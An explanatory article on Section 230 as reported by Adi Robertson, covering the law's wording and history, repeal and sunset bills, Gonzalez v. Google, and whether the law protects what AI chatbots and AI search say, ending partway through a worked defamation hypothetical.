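# Adi Robertson on Section 230 and Generative AI

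## What is Section 230, and how does Adi Robertson explain it?

Section 230 is a US law that generally protects websites, apps and internet providers from liability for what their users post. Congress enacted it in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act. Social networks, review sites, news comment sections and Wikipedia rely on it. Someone who posts a defamatory restaurant review can still be sued, but the site that hosts the review can usually get a lawsuit against it dismissed.

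Adi Robertson is senior editor for tech and policy at the technology news site The Verge and has written there since 2011, according to the site's author page, covering topics including online free expression, copyright, virtual reality and the history of computing. In *Why the internet's most important law exists* (2019), an interview with the legal scholar Jeff Kosseff, Robertson called Section 230 one of the internet's "most important and most misunderstood laws". In February 2023, Robertson asked whether it covers AI search engines and chatbots, which depends on the law's exact wording.

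### The 26 words

Most of the protection comes from one 26-word sentence in the U.S. Code: "No provider or user of an interactive computer service shall be treated as the ..." To win, a defendant must be a provider or user of such a service, the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the information, and someone else must have provided that information.

An interactive computer service is, roughly, anything that gives several users access to a computer server. Courts have read the phrase broadly. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), an overview for members of Congress, lists rulings that cover Google, Facebook, Amazon and Craigslist, along with broadband companies, web hosts and public libraries. The law also covers any "user" of such a service, and in 2006 the California Supreme Court applied it to an individual who had posted somebody else's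 article on a message board.

"Publisher or speaker" is language from defamation law, which deals with false statements that harm a reputation. A newspaper that prints a libellous letter is liable as if it had written the letter. Section 230 stops courts from treating a website like that newspaper, and the protection goes well beyond libel. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court applied it to any lawsuit over a publisher's "traditional editorial functions", such as deciding whether to publish, change or remove an item. Courts have since dismissed claims of negligence, housing discrimination and cyberstalking on the same ground. They have let claims proceed when the duty came from something other than publishing. Yahoo, for instance, could not use Section 230 against a claim that it broke a promise to remove material.

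An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the material. A company can create some items on a page and merely host others. For example, a social network that attaches its own warning label to a user's post is the content provider for the label but only hosts the post.

The words "in part" have caused most of the difficulty, because nearly every website does something to shape what its users write. Courts address this with the material contribution test, which comes from a 2008 case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com. To register, users had to complete a questionnaire that included their preferences about a roommate's gender, sexual orientation and children. The site displayed the answers on their profiles. Housing agencies sued because federal law forbids housing advertisements that state certain preferences of this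 kind. The users had supplied the answers, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the site had helped to develop them by requiring them. The court wrote that a website loses its protection if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". The site kept its protection for a blank "Additional Comments" box, where users could type whatever they liked.

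The test separates displaying unlawful content from being responsible for what makes it unlawful. Light editing does not make a platform responsible, and the Sixth Circuit has held that merely encouraging bad posts does not either. Christopher Cox, the former Republican congressman who wrote the law with the Democrat Ron Wyden, argues in *Section 230* that the law does not protect a platform that is even partly complicit in creating illegal content. In practice, plaintiffs have found such complicity hard to prove. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2023 California ruling against Facebook as one of the few in which a court found a material contribution. The case concerned tools that required advertisers to choose an age range and gender.

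### Removing posts, and the exceptions

Under a separate clause, a service is not liable for removing, in good faith, material that it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. Companies that supply filtering tools get similar protection. Courts have used the good-faith condition to deny protection to companies that blocked content for anticompetitive reasons or on a pretext. But defendants can often avoid this condition, because many courts also apply the 26 words, which don't require good faith, to decisions to remove posts.

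Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, so federal prosecutors can charge a website as they could anyone else. It also does not limit intellectual property law, so copyright complaints follow different rules from libel complaints. In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which added an exception for certain sex-trafficking claims. Smaller exceptions cover communications privacy law and state laws consistent with the section. Section 230 has no general exception for state criminal law.

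### Why Congress wrote it

Kosseff, who was then a professor at the US Naval Academy and had written a history of the law called *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet*, began the story for Robertson in the 1950s. A Los Angeles bookseller named Eleazar Smith had received 30 days in jail for stocking an erotic book. The Supreme Court found the city's ordinance unconstitutional, reasoning that no bookseller can check everything on the shelves. The decision led to a rule that distributors such as bookshops and newsstands are liable only if they knew, or should have known, that what they carried was illegal.

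Two lawsuits in the 1990s tested how the rule applied online. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal trial court compared CompuServe, an early online service, to a newsstand. The claim failed because CompuServe had no editorial control over the publication in dispute and no reason to know of the statements in it. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), an investment bank sued CompuServe's rival over message-board posts that accused the bank of fraud. Prodigy had content guidelines, screening software and "Board Leaders" who deleted offensive messages. It pointed out that it could not read every message before it was posted, but the New York trial judge held that its "conscious choice" to exercise control made it a publisher.

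A service that removed nothing was now legally safer than one that moderated its users' posts. Cox, who used both services and preferred Prodigy's light moderation, thought this created a perverse incentive, and he and Wyden set out to reverse it. The House adopted their amendment by 420 votes to 4 in August 1995.

The Senate had meanwhile voted 84 to 16 for a measure from James Exon of Nebraska that made it a crime to put indecent material where minors could see it. The sponsors of Section 230 had meant it to replace Exon's measure, but negotiators kept both in one act. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions, but Section 230 survived.

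### The platform and publisher error

Robertson's interview with Kosseff appeared on 21 June 2019, in the week that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to amend Section 230. Hawley claimed that the law was designed to keep the internet "free of political censorship". In the introduction, Robertson cites Kosseff and flatly rejects that history, and says the law has become a "bludgeon" against technology companies that critics accuse of bias.

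Section 230 does not require an online service to be neutral to keep its protection. The popular belief behind the dispute was that a service must choose between being a neutral "platform", which is protected, and a "publisher" with views of its own, which has a newspaper's liability. The word "platform" does not appear in the statute, and "publisher" appears only in a rule that courts may not treat a service as the publisher of other people's content. The nearest thing to a neutrality requirement is a finding in the preamble that the internet offers a forum for "a true diversity of political discourse", but that finding places no duty on anyone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that defends Section 230, makes the same point about the two labels and adds that a newspaper's website has the same protection as a social network when it carries someone else's words.

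Kosseff based his view partly on long conversations with Cox, Wyden and most of the lobbyists involved at the time. None of them recalled any intention that services should be neutral. They wanted companies to make judgements about content without risking liability as Prodigy had. When Robertson asked how the mistake had come about, Kosseff replied, "I have no idea!" He could say only that it had arisen in the past year or so. He said the wider partisan quarrel began after the 2016 election, when Democrats started complaining that companies moderated too little and Republicans that they moderated too much.

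Robertson then asked him to explain the distinction the law does make between a publisher and a distributor. That distinction was the central issue in *Zeran*, a case Robertson had raised from Kosseff's book. Days after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, an unknown user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts celebrating the attack and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisement, received many threats. AOL took the advertisement down after he complained, but a similar one replaced it. Zeran argued that once AOL was warned, it had at least a distributor's duty to act. The court held that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so Section 230's 26 words ruled out both forms of liability.

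The next case came from Florida, where a mother sued AOL because someone had used its chatrooms to market pornographic videos of her 11-year-old son. Kosseff told Robertson that if the Florida court had ruled before *Zeran*, there was a good chance that services would now be liable for illegal content they knew about and didn't remove. Some judges still doubt the *Zeran* reading, and Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in 2020 that Section 230 might leave distributor liability intact.

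Robertson asked whether Congress could write the supposed distinction between platforms and publishers into the law. Kosseff said he could not answer because he did not know what supporters of the distinction meant by those terms. If a platform had to be a service that filtered nothing, he said, he would probably not want to be on the internet. He mentioned the Verge journalist Casey Newton's reporting on the material that moderators have to look at.

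Kosseff did support some limits on the law. Asked for his ideal version, he said that a few bad actors do help create illegal content, and that judges should be able to let a plaintiff with a relatively strong case gather evidence on that one issue. He also favoured a limited exception for state criminal laws that resemble federal ones. He said of Hawley's bill that he had seen no good data on whether companies suppress particular political views, and that he was uneasy about five political appointees deciding who was neutral.

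The interview is better as a correction of bad history than as a test of whether the law is good. Robertson does bring up the harm done to Zeran, and the introduction acknowledges harassment victims who can't get posts removed or sue for damages, but nobody in the piece argues for abolishing Section 230. *What will changing Section 230 mean for the internet?* (2021), a later set of short interviews by Robertson, includes the victims' rights lawyer Carrie Goldberg, whose first choice was outright repeal, and the law professor Mary Anne Franks, who compared the internet under Section 230 to a car industry without safety regulations.

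### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Robertson suggested to Franks that much of what people complain about online, such as misinformation, seems to be a First Amendment issue rather than a Section 230 issue. The two are easy to confuse because the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech in the US Constitution, can also defeat a lawsuit over a post. Repealing Section 230 would not make a post illegal. The Congressional Research Service's shorter briefing (2024) explains that a plaintiff would still have to show that the service had broken some other law. Franks agreed that repeal would not make companies automatically liable, but said they would sometimes have to defend themselves in court and would sometimes lose. She also objected to treating everything online as speech. People shop and book hotels online too, and companies have used Section 230 to avoid liability for conduct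 that the First Amendment would not protect.

In *Cubby*, which came before Section 230, the plaintiff could in principle have won by proving that CompuServe knew about the defamatory statements. In *Zeran*, AOL did know, but Section 230 protected it anyway. Section 230 ends cases that the First Amendment would often only make harder to prove.

The two also differ in whose words they cover. A company can invoke the First Amendment for its own speech and for its editorial choices about other people's. It can invoke Section 230 only for information that came from someone else, so the statute doesn't protect a service that writes a defamatory sentence itself, even if the service has a strong constitutional defence. Congress can also amend or repeal Section 230 with an ordinary law, but it cannot change the Constitution that way.

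For a small website, the most valuable difference between Section 230 and constitutional protection for speech may be the cost of getting a case dismissed. A judge who applies Section 230 does not have to decide whether the Constitution protects the disputed speech, and can often dismiss a case on the complaint alone, before the expensive exchange of evidence begins. The Ninth Circuit reduced that advantage in August 2026, when it ruled in a case against Meta over social media addiction that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from being sued (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). As a result, a company that loses on Section 230 early in a case cannot appeal immediately. In EFF's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) warned of long and costly litigation for services large and small. Mike Masnick,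 in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), called early dismissal the entire key to the law's importance.

Trial judges can still dismiss a case at the outset, so the ruling hurts most when the judge gets Section 230 wrong or the question is close. But as Kosseff told Robertson in 2019, a plaintiff whose case ends that early often has no chance to show that the platform helped create the content.

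## What has Robertson reported about attempts to repeal or narrow the law?

Members of Congress who want to change Section 230 usually talk about Facebook and Google. In a symposium for the law's 25th anniversary in February 2021, Robertson pointed out that Section 230 had also created much of the rest of the web, so bills written with a few large companies in mind could affect many other services. Robertson interviewed eight people with a stake in the law, none of whom worked for Facebook or Google.

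Four of the eight mainly feared the effects of a change. Laurent Crenshaw was head of policy at Patreon, a site where fans pay artists and podcasters. He said it would be very hard for Patreon to exist if it had to check creators' work before they posted it, and that repeal would make it reconsider whom it could fund. Al Smith of the Tor Project, the small nonprofit behind the anonymity software Tor, said that even a meritless lawsuit could ruin the organization. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor, co-founded the group that runs Archive of Our Own, a library of more than 7 million fan works. Its volunteers handle complaints about abuse, and Tushnet said that Section 230 lets them do so without a lawyer reading every one. Katie Jordan of the Internet Society, which promotes access and security online, worried about companies that most users never see, such as cloud storage providers.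 She said these companies would have to look through their customers' files if they became liable for them.

Three others wanted platforms to face more liability. Carrie Goldberg had represented Matthew Herrick, whose lawsuit against the dating app Grindr failed because of Section 230. Short of full repeal, she wanted to end protection for purely malicious sites, for sites that had been warned about a harmful user, and for claims over unlawful activity such as stalking and child abuse images. Mary Anne Franks suggested replacing "information" with "speech" in the 26 words, so that the law could cover only protected speech. Yiota Souras of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children said that some large companies made great voluntary efforts to find abuse, but that no law required the others to look for it.

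Robertson challenged each side with the other's arguments. Robertson asked Goldberg whether reform would hurt small forums more than Facebook, which can afford the lawyers. Goldberg replied that liability in other industries does not depend on size, and that anyone can sue Goldberg's 13-person law firm as easily as a firm of 2,000. Robertson suggested to Tushnet that a site too large to moderate safely might simply be an unsafe product. Tushnet answered that only a site with billions in advertising revenue could employ 100,000 moderators, and that reducing online speech would also deprive people of a lot of good material.

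The interviews support Robertson's point about how many services the law covers. They are weaker evidence of how much harm a change would do, because most of the warnings were forecasts by organisations about their own interests. The effects would also differ between services. Some lawmakers wanted to make sites remove illegal content within 24 hours. Tushnet did not find that very troubling, because most sites already obey court orders, but Smith said Tor could not comply with a removal rule because it hosts no content.

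### Repeal, sunset dates and exceptions

Supporters of outright repeal want technology companies to face lawsuits like any other business. Goldberg told Robertson that the courts already have ways to prevent frivolous suits. In written testimony to a House committee, *Legislative Proposal to Sunset Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (2024), Goldberg criticised judges who dismiss a claim whenever users' content played some part in the harm. One such claim, against a seller of suicide kits, had mentioned manipulated user reviews.

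Robertson's Verge colleague Lauren Feiner reported on another family in *Section 230 turns 30 as it faces its biggest tests yet* (2026). Kristin Bride's 16-year-old son died by suicide after users of the anonymous messaging app Yolo bullied him. An appeals court eventually let Bride's suit go forward, but she said that after years of appeals over Section 230, Yolo was a shell that could not pay lawyers to defend the case.

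Opponents reply that repeal would hurt small services most. In Senate testimony, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2026) argues that the law lets platforms of every size exist and choose their own moderation rules, because nobody can easily sue them out of existence. In *Section 230 Is Way More Than Just a Social Media Liability Shield*, Public Knowledge argues that without the law, local newspapers would have to close their comment sections or pay lawyers to read each comment before publishing it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects that platforms would remove more lawful speech and large companies would gain, because new ones could not afford the legal costs. These are predictions too, but they agree with what Patreon and Tor told Robertson.

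Repeal also faces a political objection. Senator Ron Wyden, the law's co-author, told Feiner that President Trump and his allies would be in charge of writing whatever came next. Columbia Journalism Review quotes the legal scholar Jess Miers giving a similar warning to Democrats who support repeal.

A sunset law would end Section 230 on a set date, and its supporters hope the deadline will force a negotiation. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment without replacing it. Republican Lindsey Graham and Democrat Dick Durbin introduced it on 17 December 2025 with four more senators from each party. One of them, Amy Klobuchar, had given the keynote at an event that Robertson organised alongside the 2021 symposium. In the sponsors' announcement, *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025),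 Richard Blumenthal told the companies to negotiate reforms now or lose their immunity forever.

A House bill from the previous day has a different purpose. In *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces the Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act* (2025), Rep. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, complains that platforms silence people for their views. She wants to require Congress to renew Section 230 periodically, and hopes to use the first renewal to replace "otherwise objectionable" with "unlawful" in the clause on removing posts. Platforms would then lose that clause's protection when they removed lawful material. Techdirt calls the bill a repeal.

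The main weakness of the sunset idea is that its supporters disagree about its aims. Durbin wants platforms to do more about harmful posts, while Hageman wants them to remove fewer lawful ones. The Senate sponsors are also divided, since the Republican Marsha Blackburn cited censorship of conservatives as a reason for supporting the bill. If Congress could not agree on a replacement in time, the deadline would bring full repeal.

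Exceptions for specific subjects would leave most of Section 230 in place. FOSTA, the 2018 exception for certain sex-trafficking claims, is the best evidence of how such exceptions work. Souras told Robertson that no other central marketplace had replaced the classified-advertising site Backpage since it closed, and agreed that FOSTA's value was as a deterrent. Maxine Doogan, who led a legal advocacy group for sex workers, called FOSTA a disaster. She said that some advertising sites had closed, others charged large sums in bitcoin, and some workers were back on the streets.

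Feiner credits FOSTA with helping to shut down Backpage, but Souras said Backpage had closed before it. Feiner also cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the exception had produced very few court cases after three years. The small number of cases is consistent with deterrence, but it also means that sex workers suffered the harms Doogan described while few victims won anything in court.

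Wyden says he would accept a targeted change that neither restricts constitutionally protected speech nor discourages moderation. He told Feiner that every bill he had seen failed at least one of those tests.

Other bills focus on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts each user sees. In November 2025, Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Algorithm Accountability Act. It would require platforms to take reasonable care that their algorithms do not cause foreseeable injury or death, and would let victims sue for damages despite Section 230. Kelly's *Algorithm Accountability Act One Pager* (2025) compares this duty to a manufacturer's responsibility for a dangerous design. Rep. Mike Kennedy (2025) and a Democratic colleague introduced a House version.

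This bill would avoid much of the damage that Robertson's interviewees feared. Feiner reports in *Lawmakers want to let users sue over harmful social media algorithms* that it covers only for-profit social media platforms with more than a million registered users, and exempts chronological feeds and anything a user searches for directly. But Feiner also reports that groups such as EFF expect platforms to hide whatever looks risky, possibly including material meant to prevent the harms the bill targets. Techdirt objects that many of the new lawsuits would still fail under the First Amendment, but later and at greater expense. In 2025, for example, a court dismissed a gun safety group's claims that YouTube, Meta and others had radicalised a racist mass shooter, citing both Section 230 and the First Amendment.

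### Goldman's prediction

In January 2025, Robertson wrote a short post about a forecast by Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University who defends Section 230. In *2024 Internet Law Year-in-Review* (2025), Goldman had put the law on an "extinction watch list" and said he would be shocked if it survived until 2026. During his first term, Trump had vetoed a defence bill because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress had overridden him. Now Republicans were about to control both chambers and the presidency. Goldman wrote that Trump only had to ask for repeal, and he thought almost nobody in either party would vote against it.

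Goldman added that this was probably a bad time to get a Section 230 tattoo. Robertson replied that it was exactly the right time, given a personal tattoo policy of "no monuments to the living." The joke implies that the law is nearly dead, but it is too slight to count as a prediction by Robertson.

Section 230 remained in force through 2025 and turned 30 in February 2026. In *2025 Internet Law Year-in-Review*, Goldman described it as "swiss-cheesed" because judges kept finding new exceptions while the repeal bills were pending. He had overestimated how quickly Congress would act. Masnick also wrote in August 2026 that courts had been gradually weakening the law for three or four years.

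The Senate sunset bill has made no visible progress. Quiver Quantitative's tracking page, *S. 3546*, lists only the bill's introduction and its referral to the Commerce Committee on the same day. A 2026 statement on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website says the bill still awaits consideration in committee. Bills that do not pass lapse at the end of a Congress. The next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 with Democrats in control of both chambers, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. The sunset bills' sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, and the Senate bill would have to do without Durbin, who is retiring.

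A narrower bill from Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley has a better chance this year. It would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. Mollenkamp (2026) reported on 17 November, in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, that the measure was part of an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill, which Durbin hoped Congress would pass before the session ended.

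### Gonzalez v. Google

In 2023 the Supreme Court had a chance to narrow Section 230 without Congress. Islamic State gunmen had killed a student, Nohemi Gonzalez, in Paris in 2015. Her family sued Google under anti-terrorism law, arguing that YouTube had recommended the group's videos to users. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Google. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *A No-Decision Decision*, the appeals court held that Section 230 barred most of the claims and that the others failed on the merits.

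The same 2021 opinion let a similar suit, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, proceed. That suit arose from a deadly attack on a Turkish nightclub, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023). The question was whether a company aids and abets terrorism by failing to keep terrorists off a service that anyone can use. If the answer was no, both lawsuits would fail and the court would not need to interpret Section 230.

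Robertson's December 2022 preview of the cases, *The Supreme Court battle for Section 230 has begun*, identified the central issue as whether amplifying an illegal post makes a company responsible for it. The family argued that some recommendations were a kind of direct publication by YouTube itself, as were the links it generated for videos and the notifications it sent about them. They pointed out that the statute does not mention recommendations. Google said that Section 230 covered it and that weakening the law would make harmful content harder to fight.

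Robertson saw that the argument might also apply to search engines, which use algorithms to choose their results. The family answered that a search engine delivers what a user has asked for. Robertson wrote that even with that limit, the lawsuit was an attempt to police something found on almost all social media, from small sites to YouTube, and used for much more than terrorist videos. The same concern was behind the 2021 symposium.

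### The argument of 21 February 2023

Robertson's analysis of the hearing, *The Supreme Court is deciding the future of the internet*, describes the justices as "unexpectedly measured". They kept asking how a new rule would affect ordinary parts of the internet and the businesses that depend on them, and Justice Elena Kagan joked that they were not "the nine greatest experts on the internet". Their restraint was unexpected because the court was eager to overturn precedent and Justice Clarence Thomas had written ominous opinions about technology companies.

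Much of the session concerned thumbnails, the small pictures that link to videos. The family's lawyer, Eric Schnapper, argued that a thumbnail combines a user's image with a web address that YouTube creates, so part of it is YouTube's own content. Several justices doubted that generating an address should make a site lose its protection. Kagan raised the broader problem that nearly everything people see online has passed through some algorithm, and that Congress wrote Section 230 before such algorithms were common.

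Robertson illustrated the problem with two hypothetical cases. In the first, a search engine links to a defamatory page because a user searched for the false claim, and holding the search engine liable could endanger search itself. In the second, which came from Justice Sonia Sotomayor, a website's owners deliberately write an algorithm to be "in cahoots with ISIS", and giving the site full protection would be hard to defend. Robertson was somewhat surprised that nobody mentioned a ruling that a site's design can be discriminatory even when users fill in the information. That description matches the Roommates.com case, which could have helped the court distinguish the two examples.

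Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that a ruling for Twitter in *Taamneh* might let the Court avoid Section 230, and Brett Kavanaugh wondered whether Congress, rather than the Court, should make any sweeping change. Thomas asked why YouTube should be liable for a system that treated terrorist videos the same way as videos about cats or Uzbek pilaf.

Robertson called the hearing a relief but did not predict an outright win for Google. The company's lawyer, Lisa Blatt, had warned that without Section 230, websites would either remove anything legally doubtful or stop looking at what they hosted. Robertson was unsure how far that defence would go, especially for AI search, which Justice Neil Gorsuch raised repeatedly.

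The court heard *Taamneh* the next day. On The Verge's live page, Robertson noted that free speech had hardly come up until Kavanaugh asked whether a television interview with a terrorist leader would count as material support. Schnapper replied that the First Amendment would solve that problem. Another Verge writer, T.C. Sottek, reported that Twitter's lawyer said in rebuttal that only four of the complaint's 545 pages mentioned recommendations.

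### The ruling

The court decided both cases on 18 May 2023, largely as Barrett had suggested. Robertson reported in *Supreme Court rules against reexamining Section 230* that the court unanimously found, in an opinion by Thomas, that Twitter had not aided and abetted the Turkish attack. Aiding and abetting requires an affirmative act of meaningful participation, and Twitter had treated Islamic State like its billion other users. Thomas compared Twitter to a phone company, which nobody blames when criminals arrange a drug deal by phone.

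Thomas applied the same reasoning to recommendation algorithms. He considered them part of the service's general infrastructure because they matched any content with any user likely to watch it. He contrasted this with a platform that consciously chose to promote one terrorist group's content.

In its short, unsigned *Gonzalez* opinion, the court said that the family's claims were materially identical to those against Twitter and seemed to fail for the same reason, so it declined to address Section 230. Robertson reported that the court dismissed the complaint. Strictly speaking, it vacated the Ninth Circuit's decision and sent the case back for that court to reconsider, as Washington Legal Foundation's *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) records.

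Before the ruling, some commentators warned that a defeat for YouTube would "break the internet". The law firm Proskauer expected such a defeat to create at least a major exception for automated tools that organise or recommend users' content. The court created no exception, but it did not confirm that Section 230 covers recommendations either. Goldman told First Amendment Watch that he was slightly disappointed but more relieved, because even a ruling for YouTube would almost certainly have added troublesome qualifications to the law.

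Robertson thought Thomas's passage on "agnostic" algorithms might weaken a common argument for holding social media companies liable, which is that recommending a post goes beyond hosting it. But Thomas was interpreting the law on aiding and abetting, and left lower courts free to read Section 230 differently. In 2024 the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, did so in *Anderson v. TikTok*. It held that a platform's recommendations are its own speech and fall outside Section 230, which is close to what the Gonzalez family had wanted.

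The Third Circuit relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that treated moderation as speech under the First Amendment. Goldman called this "spectacularly bad reasoning" because the majority in *Moody* never mentioned Section 230. After the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez*, Robertson wrote that the case would almost certainly not be the last on Section 230. The day after the court decided *Moody*, Thomas and Gorsuch urged it to take another, according to Bloomberg Law's *Section 230's Original Intent Offers Touchstone for Online Safety*.

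## Does Section 230 cover what an AI search engine or chatbot says?

Robertson took up this question in *The Supreme Court could be about to decide the legal fate of AI search*, published on 16 February 2023, five days before the Court heard *Gonzalez*. Google and Microsoft had just demonstrated AI search, in which a language model writes a summary with footnotes instead of only listing links. In the demonstrations, Google's chatbot Bard got an astronomy fact wrong, and Microsoft's Bing made up financial results for a public company. Robertson considered what would happen if such an error defamed someone, and found almost no direct precedent.

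### From links to hallucinations

Robertson writes that an ordinary search engine that links to a false page can argue that the content belongs to someone else, and that Section 230 gives it some protection. The protection still applies after light editing. Kosseff told Robertson that a news site could correct the grammar in a defamatory comment without becoming responsible for its message. Robertson concludes that an AI tool that only changes a few words might not be responsible either.

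Section 230's coverage of summaries is less certain. An AI search engine may pass on a false claim from the web, as ordinary search engines do, but in new sentences. Robertson expected many future cases to depend on whether the engine was repeating somebody else's unlawful speech or producing its own. Courts might have to decide how much an engine can summarise before the speech becomes its own, and earlier rulings about people who edited posts by hand would offer only limited guidance.

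Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had suggested that the new Bing raised basically the same legal issues as the old one. Robertson thought that view didn't fully apply to hallucinations, the false statements that a language model produces itself. Robertson wrote that a company whose engine introduces an error is on "shaky legal ground under any version of Section 230", though nobody would know how shaky until a case reached court.

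If *Gonzalez* had removed protection for recommendations, even accurate summaries could have become risky. Robertson thought judges might hesitate to apply such a rule to ordinary search engines, which everyone already used, but might give less leeway to newer services, especially ones that present results as the direct speech of a digital persona. Kosseff feared that the Supreme Court, which had not interpreted Section 230 in the law's 27 years, would make a rule so specific to the technology of 2023 that it would soon look outdated.

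Robertson also expected the political climate to influence judges. They had read the law broadly, but hostility to technology companies had grown, and the Supreme Court had shown it was willing to discard precedent when it overturned *Roe v. Wade*. In the end, *Gonzalez* did not produce a stricter rule.

Robertson noted that even without Section 230, someone who sues for defamation must show, among other things, that the statement was false and did harm. Robertson also pointed out that a user might enter dozens of queries to make Bard accuse a celebrity of murder. At the time, no judge had ruled on whether the law would treat that accusation like one that appeared in reply to the celebrity's name alone.

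### Who creates a chatbot's answer?

Specialists soon disagreed about how the statute applied. Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar, argued in the online publication *Lawfare* that a model helps create its output, so the company behind it is an information content provider and has no protection. But he warned that companies would restrict or withdraw their products if any user's prompt could lead to expensive litigation, and that start-ups would suffer more than Google or Microsoft.

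Jess Miers replied in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. The Washington Post's *The Technology 202* (2023) noted that she worked at the time for Chamber of Progress, a trade group with funding from Google, Apple and Amazon. Miers argued that ChatGPT is like the blank comment box for which Roommates.com kept its protection, because it produces nothing until a user prompts it. She also argued that its output is entirely other people's text from the web, rearranged by an algorithm. Courts had already protected search engines that did something similar. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, the Sixth Circuit applied Section 230 to the snippets Google generates under its results. In *Obado v. Magedson*, another court applied it to autocomplete, the search terms an engine suggests as a user types.

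The statute's words "in whole or in part" support Perault because they allow several parties to be providers of the same content. A prompt may make the user a content provider, but the company can still be one. The comparison with the comment box is also weak, since the box displayed only what users had typed and a chatbot adds new words. The snippet ruling concerned text that already existed on a website, so it helps a company when its model condenses a real page, but not when the model invents a claim.

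Perault's argument can also go too far. Courts do not apply "in part" literally, because under the material contribution test a service loses protection only if it helps make the content unlawful. A model that accurately rewords a false accusation has helped to write the sentence without supplying the falsehood. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, drew a similar distinction when speaking to Nolan (2025) for *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*. She said that protection often survives when AI pulls out quotes, snippets or sources, but that a chatbot's newly written answers look much more like authored speech.

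Miers has since changed her mind. In 2023 she had already told a reader in Techdirt's comments that her strongest argument was the user's prompt, not the remixing of other people's text. By January 2026 she was a law professor at the University of Akron. In Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, she says that chatbots express their developers' editorial choices, so the companies are "at least partial 'creators'" and Section 230 does not protect them. She now favours a new immunity designed for generative AI, and finds it hard to justify liability when a user has deliberately bypassed reasonable safeguards.

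*The Pipe, Not the Posts*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, also argues for protection, drawing on what the Supreme Court wrote about "agnostic" algorithms in *Taamneh*. But Twitter's algorithm only delivered posts that users had written.

The law's co-authors, Wyden and Cox, agree with Perault. Miers acknowledged in Techdirt that both had suggested the law gives generative AI no immunity. Cox told The Washington Post in 2023, as quoted in Reason, that a protected service must not have "contributed to the creation or development of the content". Read literally, Cox's version would deny protection even to an accurate summary, which goes further than the material contribution test. The co-authors' view is good evidence of what they wanted, but judges have to apply the text Congress enacted.

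Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at the *Gonzalez* hearing. According to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, he said AI now generates poetry and polemics, and that this goes beyond choosing or digesting content. His remark was not part of any ruling.

### The ruling in Bouck v. Meta

In October 2025, Nolan reported that no US court had decided whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content. The closest ruling so far came from a federal trial court in California on 24 March 2026, and Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) describes it in detail. In that case, *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after seeing fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which uses generative AI to expand on an advertiser's message,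 had written some of the false text.

Meta invoked Section 230 and lost. Judge Richard Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced the text without the scammers' input, but wrote that the language "is still the creation of Meta". This comes close to rejecting Miers's 2023 argument about prompts. On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a case about similar frauds, because those plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements. Goldman suggests *Bouck* could be read to mean that Section 230 still covers a model that repeats material word for word, but not one that produces something new.

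*Bouck* is a weak precedent. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that the judge took the plaintiffs' allegations as true and made no findings of fact, and that the ruling does not bind other courts. The plaintiffs lost in June, when Seeborg held that if Meta had helped to write the false statements, the suit was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute barred their state-law claims. No appeals court appears to have decided the Section 230 question. Even so, two lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson (2026) see courts becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 at the start of generative AI cases.

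### One accusation, four ways

Suppose an accountant named Maria Lund is falsely accused of theft. Whether Section 230 covers the accusation depends on how it reaches the reader.

(a) If a blogger makes the accusation and a search engine links to the post, Section 230 protects the search engine for the link and, under *O'Kroley*, for an automatic snippet. Lund can sue the blogger. A narrower ruling in *Gonzalez* would probably have changed little, because even the family suing Google did not want such a ruling to cover search results.

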